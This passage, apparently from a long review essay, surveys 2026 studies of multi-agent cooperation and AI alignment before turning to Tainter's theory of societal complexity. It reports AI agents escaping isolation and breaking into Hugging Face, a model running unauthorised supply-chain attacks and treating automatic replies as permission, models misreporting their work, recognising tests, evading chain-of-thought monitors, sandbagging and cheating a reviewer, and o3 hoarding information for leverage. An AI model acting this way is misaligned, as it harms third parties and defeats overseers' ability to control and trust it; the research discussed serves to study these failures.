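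Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of the best possible total. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, although its weaker relative o3-mini reached 50%. A low score could mean that the agents refused to help or that they played badly, so Yadav and his co-authors ran the game twice more with a program doing half of the exchange. In one version, the program requested every missing piece on each agent's behalf and the agents decided whether to send it, so a model that still did badly was presumably holding information back. In the other, the program truthfully answered every request and the agents did the asking and submitting, so a low score showed incompetence. The table gives each score as a share of the best possible total.

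| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash cooperated willingly but made careless mistakes. The o3 agents did almost perfectly when they received help automatically, and terribly when they had to give it. Their private notes also suggest that they were unwilling to help. About 39% of o3's notes contained phrases about withholding information or gaining leverage, while none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. The o3 agents treated information as something to trade, although every agent could have had all of it without giving anything in return. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will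 be a great bargaining chip".

The test is harder to interpret for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the program made the requests, but extra requests should not have hurt a model that was merely unwilling. In the ordinary game, o3-mini had answered 95% of requests and hardly ever mentioned withholding in its notes. When the program made the requests, o3-mini also failed to submit about two fifths of the tasks for which it had all the information. The number of requests may have confused it. Because o3 and o3-mini scored almost the same on the test of willingness, that test cannot explain why o3-mini did so much better in the ordinary game.

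The evidence also doesn't show that more capable models cooperate less. Yadav and colleagues compared the eight models' results with their scores on a popular public ranking and found a correlation of only 0.16. With so few models, the true relationship could be anything from fairly strongly negative to strongly positive. The best performer, Gemini-2.5-Pro, was also one of the most capable models in the group.

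Small changes to the rules, all of a kind that managers use with people, helped more than one might expect. When the experimenters paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information, a tenth of what a finished task earned, o3 completed almost three times as many tasks, though still only half of the possible total. Spelling out the best policy in three short steps doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' earnings helped most models, perhaps because they stopped treating the game as a contest, but Claude Sonnet 4 did 15% worse without that information.

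### Selfish agents under different rules

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Different models played one another, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. When they played a game once under the ordinary rules, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time.

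Defecting is hardly a moral failing here, because it is the right choice for a player who plays once and wants only its own points. GPT-4o's cooperation was not clearly a virtue either, because in some games it recognised the best move and then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". So newer models may seem less cooperative than older ones partly because they make fewer mistakes.

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that give a selfish player a reason to cooperate. For example, the two villages might sign a contract under which a village that fishes freely pays 3 to one that limits its catch. A village that fishes freely while its neighbour limits its catch then gets 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by limiting its catch too. The neighbour gets 3 instead of nothing, so each village does best to limit its catch whatever the other does. The villages could also let a mediator decide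 for them. It limits the catch for both if both have signed up, and fishes freely for a village that has signed up alone. The mediator resembles the programs that read each other's code, but the only information it needs is who has signed up. In the experiment, the agents proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

In the next table, 0% is what the players would earn if everyone defected, and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

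| Rule | How it worked | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | A single game | 7% |
| Reputation, longer record | A new partner each round, whose record includes the past of earlier partners | 23% |
| Reputation, short record | A new partner each round, whose own recent moves are visible | 32% |
| Repetition | The same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| Mediation | A third party decides for those who sign up | 70% |
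| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% |

Theory did not predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues proved that, given enough information about the past and a good enough chance of further rounds, all of these rules can sustain full cooperation among rational players. Everyone defecting also remains possible under each rule. Reputation did worst. Oddly, the agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated with someone else than with a partner that had no record. Giving them more history made things slightly worse. In the closest comparable experiment with people, participants tended to give more in indirect exchanges than in direct ones. But that experiment tested whether people who had received help went on to help someone else, not whether they rewarded a partner's good record.

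In one simulation, users gradually switched from models that earned little to those that earned more. This selection lowered earnings from 7% to 2% when no rule was added, but raised them to 99% or more with repetition, mediation or contracts. Much of the earlier shortfall had come from weaker models, such as GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, which often failed to sign up with a mediator even when that was clearly in their interest. Like the higher-scoring students, the more capable agents cooperated better once the rules rewarded cooperation.

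Models still competed over shares under enforceable contracts, however. In the mixed population, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56% of its share of the payoff from full cooperation because it was sometimes too generous to occasional defectors, while one version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 114%. The software also enforced every contract perfectly and at no cost. Fearon's warring states would have no trouble making peace under those conditions. The experiment shows that models can design and use a binding agreement, but it assumes reliable enforcement, which is the difficult part according to the theory of commitment problems.

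### Choosing alike and choosing apart

Sometimes agents have no conflict and only need to make matching choices. Two people who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an answer a focal point. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models questions of this kind, using two sets of 14 questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured how likely two randomly chosen players were to give the same answer without communicating.

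When trying to coordinate, the models did about as well as the Amsterdam participants but clearly worse than the Nottingham participants. Many of the Nottingham questions depended on culture, and the models tended to pick whichever option was central in the list or pattern. When the researchers asked for the answer with the most cultural relevance to humans, the models did as well as people or better, so they already had the cultural information but did not use it until prompted.

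Aharon and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings and found no clear improvement with more reasoning. The model often wrote a longer and longer justification, then chose the first option in a list that the experimenters had shuffled. Reasoning can rule out bad options, but if every option is equally good as long as both players choose it, there may be no argument for one over another, and the players have to share a habit to coordinate.

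A larger model did help in a second game, which mixed cooperation with competition. Each player assigned a set of disks either to itself or to its partner. If both assigned a disk to the same player, that player received its value, and if they disagreed, both received a penalty. The models played against recorded moves of university students. With the standard instructions, the students averaged 19 points against the smaller GPT-oss-20B and 32 against GPT-oss-120B, while each model averaged about 28.5. The larger model avoided wasteful disputes, and its partner got nearly all of the benefit. Model size and length of reasoning, which are both loosely called intelligence, had quite different effects here.

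In other situations, agents need to choose differently from one another. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource with room for between one and six of them, like a row of charging points for electric cars. If too many tried at once, the system overloaded, and those that had held back scored a point instead. The agents saw only how many had tried in recent rounds. In the simplest population, every agent tried at random with the same probability. The more elaborate populations combined different language models, changed their behaviour in response to results, or sorted themselves into groups with similar habits.

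When there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, the random ones caused the fewest overloads. When there was room for clearly more than half, the diverse agents that learned from results did best and hardly ever overloaded the system. This is partly because agents in the most elaborate population tended to settle into two blocs of three and one agent on its own, and a bloc of three fits into four places but not into two. Copies of one model that learned from the same results did worst under scarcity, since all seven could try to enter at once.

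It is useful to know the ratio of places to agents in advance, but the experiment hardly tests intelligence. The agents ran on tiny models such as GPT-2, from 2019, and used them only to predict the next number in a list. Johnson uses "sophistication" to mean a mixture of diversity, learning and grouping. The random agents also had an advantage, because he set each one's chance of trying for a place to the ratio of places to agents. With two places for seven agents, that alone keeps overloads to about 32% of rounds. An experiment he did with Dhwanil Mori may be better evidence for the claim in his title. He reports that larger commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than small ones in the same game.

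### Better agents or better rules

If a group of agents is failing, its owner can buy a more capable model or change the rules by which the agents share information. Han (2026) compared these options in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*. One puzzle had 12 possible answers and 16 clues, and no agent saw enough clues to solve it alone. Small models with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) followed a fixed routine that divided up the clues, checked each agent's report and collected the valid ones in a single table. Their success rate was 58 percentage points higher than that of a 70-billion-parameter model that made the same number of attempts without the routine.

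Han then varied how many of the decisive clues reached the discussion. The small models were right 26% of the time when 36% of the clues were available, 96% of the time when 76% were, and every time when all were. A stronger reasoner may make better use of the same clues, but it cannot use clues it never receives. Hayek made a similar point about planners who lack local knowledge.

In three other tasks, Han gave leading models all the raw records and tested whether a rule for sorting them still helped. The rule helped DeepSeek V3.2 a great deal and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat, but it did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, because that model could sort the records itself. This result is the best experimental support for Habryka among these studies. Some institutions exist because their members cannot keep track of everything, and a capable enough agent makes those institutions unnecessary.

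In Han's simulation, where some agents had a reason to lie, checking one report in ten raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%, a larger gain than making the agents one step better at judging the facts. But when inspectors could not tell false reports from true ones, even severe penalties achieved nothing. A treaty that punished secret training runs would also achieve nothing if nobody could detect them.

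The evidence is thin in places. Han is the only author, most of the tasks are artificial, and the tests of leading models used just ten trials for each task. The agents that lied were simple simulations. When Han gave Llama and Mistral models a chance to lie, they told the truth in all 2,400 decisions. This is reassuring about those models, but it means the theory of deterrence hasn't been tested on them.

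Newer models have since overtaken every model in these experiments. The o1 models, GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 are now several generations old, and even GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are well behind GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. Individual scores are therefore a poor guide to current agents, especially as behaviour can change sharply between models from the same company. In one dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time and GPT-5.2 almost never did. Results that depend on the structure of the task should last longer, because a newer model still can't use a clue it hasn't received, and a penalty for cheating won't deter it if the cheating can't be detected.

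### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents cooperated during an OpenAI test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the outside world. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack a few days later, before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

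METR investigated independently and reported its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, and that stealing the answers was a secondary aim.

The agents in this attack were copies working on one task, which is about the easiest case for coordination. They did not have to divide a prize or trust a rival's promise. The attack therefore does not prove Wei Dai's prediction that AI systems would coordinate far better than people, because his merging AIs would first have to settle their differences, and copies with the same task have none. It also shows little about whether an American and a Chinese AI could strike a bargain, or whether Krier's agents could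 settle a dispute between a factory and its neighbours.

Still, the o3 agents were also copies with a common goal, and they hoarded information they could have shared at no loss to themselves, so being identical is evidently not enough to make agents cooperate. The agents in the attack shared information on a vast scale, without instructions and despite measures meant to keep them apart. This suggests that newer agents may be much better at working together, but an incident can't establish this as an experiment could, because people investigate the groups of agents that break into a company and seldom hear about those that fail to organise anything. The count also doesn't show why around 500 agents stayed out. They may have declined, or never had the chance.

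The board also fits Han's account of what makes a group effective. An agent working alone has only its own discoveries, however intelligent it is. With a shared board, each agent could build on what hundreds of others had found. The board gave the agents something like an institution, so OpenAI was right to try to keep them apart, even though the safeguard failed.

Better isolation would prevent agents from pooling discoveries, but it might not prevent them from acting together. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family match one another's choices much more often than models in a mixed group do, even without communicating. Many copies facing the same obstacle may therefore all try the same way around it. Copies also make poor guards for one another, because if an agent sees a reason to join an attack, its guard is likely to see it too. Using different models as guards would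 reduce that risk, but Tewolde and colleagues warn that the rules that helped agents cooperate in *CoopEval* could also help them collude. Cooperation among AI systems is good for people only if the systems' goals include people's interests.

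## Whether greater intelligence makes AI systems easier to align

Habryka's argument for the end of institutional struggle assumes that people can direct AI systems far more competent than themselves. Optimists sometimes expect this to become easier as the systems get smarter. They may mean that a smarter system better understands what people want, that it is more inclined to do it, or that it can help with research on making AI systems behave well. The first claim is hardly in dispute. Someone who asks a current model to delete duplicate photos does not usually have to tell it to keep one copy of each. The other two claims are much less certain. Even if both are true, people could still use well-aligned systems to do harm, as Casper emphasised.

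### Knowing what people want

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, after the mathematical word for directions at right angles, because a mind could move along one scale without moving along the other. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A system could have enormous skill of this kind and use it only to make paperclips. It could also understand human morality perfectly well, as a historian of the Aztecs can predict what a priest would have done without sharing his religion. (The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal.)

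If the thesis is true, understanding does not guarantee good conduct. Suppose a developer rewards an AI system whenever its program passes a set of tests. A weak system can earn the reward only on problems it can solve. A stronger one may notice that it could also earn the reward by writing a program that passes the tests but does nothing else useful. It knows the developer wants working software, but the developer rewards it for passing the tests.

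The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that the fear of superintelligence relies on two meanings of "intelligence". A system that could outwit humanity in every field would need general intelligence, which should include the ability to ask whether paperclips are worth making. A system that could not ask this would be less intelligent than the argument supposes. But a system that examines its goals needs some standard to judge them by. A mother who asks whether to keep caring about her children will normally consult values that include caring about them. An AI system that judged its goal by its present values might likewise decide to keep it. The outcome would be different if there were moral truths that motivated every mind that understood them. Bostrom answered that a system might lack the fuller rationality needed to understand such truths and still be extremely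 good at achieving its goals.

A better reply accepts the thesis but questions how much it matters. The thesis is about all possible minds, and developers select from these by training a model on a vast amount of human writing, then rewarding it for being helpful and honest. A model that has learned what honesty is from thousands of novels and court reports may need only a few more examples to learn to be honest. If so, intelligence and good conduct would tend to go together in the systems people build, even though logic doesn't require it.

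This reply seems right, but it makes alignment depend on what developers reward. The link between intelligence and alignment could weaken as developers rely more on rewarding results, as in the software example. Whether it has weakened is an empirical question.

### Better in some tests, worse in others

OpenAI's own tests give the optimists some support. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is more capable and better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

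Astra also became better at ignoring instructions that outsiders plant in web pages and documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. Greater intelligence may have helped, because telling an owner's instructions from a stranger's takes understanding. But OpenAI had also trained Astra against an automated attacker, and the figures do not show how much of the improvement came from that training.

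The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave OpenAI's models a security test inside a simulation and looked for attacks on software outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour, so ordinary users would not see attacks at this rate.

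Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and GPT-5.5 may have completed none partly because it lacked the skill. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models, whether or not it completed an attack. Even when AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the simulation, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

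Astra behaved better than the older models in one respect, which is that it often asked for permission before attacking, and they never did. It received an automatic reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Evidently it had not reliably learned that it needed a real answer.

OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because the tests put Astra in different situations. OpenAI had changed its training and safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face, and a model may apply what it learned in training to similar tests but not to unfamiliar ones. AISI based its simulation on earlier incidents and thinks this approach could find many more failures. It says that the problem of finding kinds of failure no earlier model has shown is still unsolved.

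In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did badly in the company's own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI would keep the base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problem, and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

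GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. If it was built on the same base model as GPT-6.1, as OpenAI's plan implies, OpenAI got acceptable conduct from one version and unacceptable conduct from another with much the same underlying knowledge. That would fit Bostrom's thesis. It would also be fairly good news, because it would mean developers can correct a model's conduct without making it less capable.

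Over the same months, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing recent incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It kept the estimate at "low" three weeks later in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Without its usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, although it resisted planted instructions at least as well as the earlier Opus 5.

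Smaller lapses also happen outside formal tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around a restriction on data. Anthropic judged that these did very little harm and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. In a more serious case, agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

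None of this shows a steady trend in either direction. Developers have made newer models better at avoiding many known kinds of misbehaviour. But newer models can do more harm when they misbehave, so a lower failure rate does not necessarily mean less expected harm. A model that goes wrong half as often but does three times the damage each time causes 50% more damage overall.

### Models that recognise a test

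Most of these results come from tests, and a model may behave better when it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half of its tests, its developers will measure a rate of 5%. If a smarter version recognises 95% of them, they will measure 0.5%, even though it still misbehaves in 10% of real tasks.

In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that its user needed. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also noted more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited these remarks, believing it was in a test made the model less likely to act covertly, and believing it was not made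 it more likely. The training may still have improved o3's conduct a good deal, but part of the fall came from the model getting better at recognising tests.

OpenAI has since seen more signs that models are aware of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading over time, a model that only matches its predecessor's score has probably got worse. That is plausible, but it assumes that the newer model earned some of its score by recognising tests, which the score alone can't establish. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results on Astra. Anthropic accepts in its *Risk Report* (2026) that awareness of testing may be more common than it believes, and that a model's inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

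Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, which might reveal a plan to do something forbidden. But OpenAI states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

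Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. But people use monitoring to judge safety. If monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, a model that writes less incriminating reasoning will receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. Some of Astra's improvement on the 54,000 coding tasks could come from this. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a statement to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

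### Random and systematic failures

A smarter system that is badly aligned might pursue the wrong goal consistently, or it might simply do foolish things at random. People would need different defences in the two cases. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of failure becomes more common. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

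error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, as when it gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the random part, as when its answers scatter. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so 0 means all the error is systematic and 1 means all of it is random.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about safety, though not every model did every task. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more random its errors became. The pattern also appeared when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it was not merely the result of hard questions requiring more reasoning.

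Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more random, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. As the networks got larger, their ability to aim for the right target improved faster than their ability to move towards it consistently.

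Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, the danger would be closer to the accidents Perrow studied than to Bostrom's paperclip maker. But error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that is random. If a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is random, and a large one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is random, the random share doubles from 25% to 50% even though the amount of random error halves.

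The tasks also had clear right answers that matched what the models had learned to aim for. Hägele and colleagues expect systematic error to dominate where developers have rewarded the wrong thing, because a more capable model will be better at earning that reward. Their study therefore gives little reassurance about the system that learns to pass tests instead of writing useful programs.

A failure can also be random from one run to the next and purposeful within a run. Suppose AISI's runs were repeated attempts at one task, each scored 1 if the model completed an attack and 0 if it didn't. If p is the share of runs with an attack, the average squared error is p. This splits into p² of bias and p(1 − p) of variance, so error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 1 − p. That gives about 0.71 for Astra and 0.94 for Sol. By this measure both models mostly failed at random, but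 an attack that deceives people and plants harmful software takes many well-chosen steps. The harm to a company from such an attack would be much the same even if the model had made no attack in earlier runs.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Even if intelligence doesn't make an AI system well disposed, it could still speed up alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described using language models to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems smarter than their supervisors. A study in August gave language models a task whose results are easier to measure.

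In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and making things up. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agents posted their results to a shared forum so they could build on one another's work.

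A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, if a model is honest in 60% of cases and a method raises this to 94%, it gains 34 of the 40 possible percentage points and scores 85%. To stop agents from making a model safe by making it useless, the evaluator rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

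The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly held up in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The shared forum seems to have helped, as Han's work on pooled clues would suggest. When Chen and colleagues removed it in an experiment on flattery, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but they tried this only once.

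They also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. These researchers worked on seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. After about six hours of work on average, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. The agents' work cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 the human researchers received.

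Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck and is likely to overstate how good that method is. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas. They suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

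In another test, the agents did no better when Chen and colleagues gave them a human idea to start from. This result is perhaps more striking than that of the contest, because both groups of agents could revise their work. It suggests that for well-defined failures like these, human researchers may soon contribute mainly by deciding which failures matter and how to detect them.

In the experiment closest to Habryka's hope, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to produce training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Its best solution used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a somewhat weaker system did much of the job of aligning a stronger one. But the score covered only the ten chosen failures,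 and Sonnet 5 had tuned its solution to the same kind of audit that produced the score.

### Work that people cannot check

These experiments all depended on having a score. Some alignment failures have no test, because they are new or because weaker models showed them too rarely for anyone to build one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

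Agents may also aim for the score instead of the result. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The rate is low, but the monitors ran on Opus 4.8, as the agents did, and might share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

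In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine each generation of AI helping to align the next. This could fail because the agents sabotage the work, or because agents and people find no solution, in which case people at least know that they have failed. They are most concerned that, even if no agent cheats, an honest mistake could go unnoticed and people would go ahead with a dangerous system, believing it was safe.

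Suppose an agent develops a detector for deception and shows that it works in 10,000 trials. The trials contain only kinds of deception that researchers already know how to produce. To decide whether the detector would work on a future system that deceives in some other way, people have to judge how well the trials represent that system. They can't find out by giving the system a chance to seize power. Mathematical proofs, such as those in the theory of agreements between programs, are easy to check, but much of alignment research consists of arguments like the one for this detector.

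Having more reviewers may not help much. If each of five independent reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a mistake, all five will miss it about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002). If the reviewers are copies of one model that all miss the same mistakes, the chance is still 30%. Researchers could plant mistakes to measure how many the reviewers catch, but they can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of.

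Small errors could also add up over generations. If each generation of AI systems trained the next and passed on 98% of its aims, about a third of the original aims would be lost after 20 generations (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), even though no single step looked alarming. If each passed on 99.9%, 98% would remain.

Aims can't really be measured in percentages, and which 2% is lost matters more than the amount. The calculation also assumes that every loss is permanent. At present, people can compare each new model with what they originally wanted and retrain it, as OpenAI planned to do after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. If they could restore half of what was missing after each generation, the loss would level off at about 2%. Random errors would also partly cancel out. Twenty shifts of 2 units each in random directions typically leave a system about 9 units from where it began, compared with 40 units if every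 shift is in the same direction.

But losses may also speed up, because a system that is slightly less committed to its original aims may put less effort into passing them on. If the share lost began at 2% and grew by a tenth with each generation, only about 30% of the aims would remain after 20 generations. Correction also depends on systems reporting their own faults and on people being able to recognise faults. GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to leave out known obstacles is a small example of the kind of error that would matter most, because if a system passed it on, every later error would be harder to find.

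## Whether social complexity arises from solving problems

Societies are already full of offices, rules and procedures. Even AI systems that did exactly what people wanted might add to these rather than remove them, depending partly on why societies accumulate them. Tainter thinks people add complexity to solve problems. Other writers attribute it to war, to rulers who want more tribute, or to officials who want more staff.

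### The curve and the spiral

*The Collapse of Complex Societies* (Tainter, 1988) draws the benefit of complexity as a curve that rises steeply, flattens and then falls. The figures below are invented to follow that shape. Each unit of complexity costs 4, and C units bring a total benefit of 20C − C².

| Complexity | Benefit | Cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84 | 24 | 60 |
| 8 | 96 | 32 | 64 |
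| 10 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 14 | 84 | 56 | 28 |
| 16 | 64 | 64 | 0 |

This society does best at 8 units. At 14 it gets the same benefit as at 6 but uses more than twice the resources. It could survive losing 40 to an invasion at 8 units, but not at 14. Tainter therefore thinks that a society far along the curve will eventually collapse, because a large enough shock will come. He is much less interested in what kind of shock it is, such as a drought or an invasion.

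Some of Tainter's evidence measures falling returns directly. According to Soviet figures from 1924, each of a worker's first two years of schooling raised his skills by 14.5%, the third by 8%, and the next three by 4 or 5% each. Tainter's figures on American health care are less convincing. He divides life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health, and finds that this ratio fell by more than 57% between 1930 and 1982, as spending rose from 3.3% to 10.5% of income and life expectancy rose from 59.7 to 74.5 years. But the ratio treats every year of life as a result of medicine, so life expectancy would have had to reach 190 years to keep it level. The returns on medicine may well have fallen, but this ratio would have fallen almost whatever had happened.

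Complexity and energy use also drive each other up. In a 2022 interview on Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, Tainter said that surplus energy has occasionally come first, as with intensive farming and fossil fuels, and people have used it up on larger families, settled towns and specialists. More often a problem comes first. People respond with a new office or technology, and then have to find the energy to run it. He calls the process "seductive" because each addition looks manageable and nobody adds up the total. In *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, Tainter (2011) concludes that conservation cannot be enough, because new problems will keep demanding more resources.

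### Rome and Byzantium

Rome's early conquests were so profitable that its citizens stopped paying some taxes. But Rome could spend a conquered treasury only once, and then had to pay for a garrison and a governor for centuries. Some provinces, including Spain and Macedonia, cost more than they yielded. When the empire ran out of rich neighbours to loot, it had to meet each new crisis by taxing its own people, about 90% of whom were farmers.

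From 235 to 284 the empire had at least 27 recognised emperors and suffered invasions, civil wars and plague. It survived by enlarging its army and administration. Tainter puts the army at just over 300,000 before this crisis, 400,000 when Diocletian took power in 284, and 650,000 by the end of the fourth century. Diocletian divided the government among four rulers, each with his own court, and may have doubled the number of officials. The soldiers were the larger expense, since the new civil administration cost only about as much as two or three extra legions.

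Emperors paid for much of this by putting less silver in the coins. The denarius was about half silver under Septimius Severus, who died in 211. By the 260s a newer coin, officially worth two denarii, contained less than 5%. Nine litres of wheat cost half a denarius in the second century. Diocletian fixed the price at 100 denarii in 301, and by 338 the same amount sold in Egypt for more than 10,000. Once its money was nearly worthless, the government collected taxes in supplies, conscripted craftsmen and ordered villagers to farm deserted land. Many small farmers gave up their holdings and became tenants on large estates, and others turned to banditry. So the reforms saved the empire for a time but left an exhausted population to pay for its defence.

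The eastern half of the empire lasted much longer, and it is Tainter's only example of a state that survived by simplifying. In the seventh century Arab armies took about half of Byzantium's territory, and with it half of its revenue. The government replaced most of its professional army with soldiers who lived as farmers. People left nearly all the cities for villages or fortified hilltops, and hardly anyone wrote anything except lives of saints. Tainter told McKenzie (2025), in *Fragile, impermanent things*, that the Byzantines simplified only because "their backs were to the wall", and he counts the change as a collapse. A state can leave the far side of the curve, but this example suggests that it does so after losing the means to stay there.

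### What Tainter says about the present

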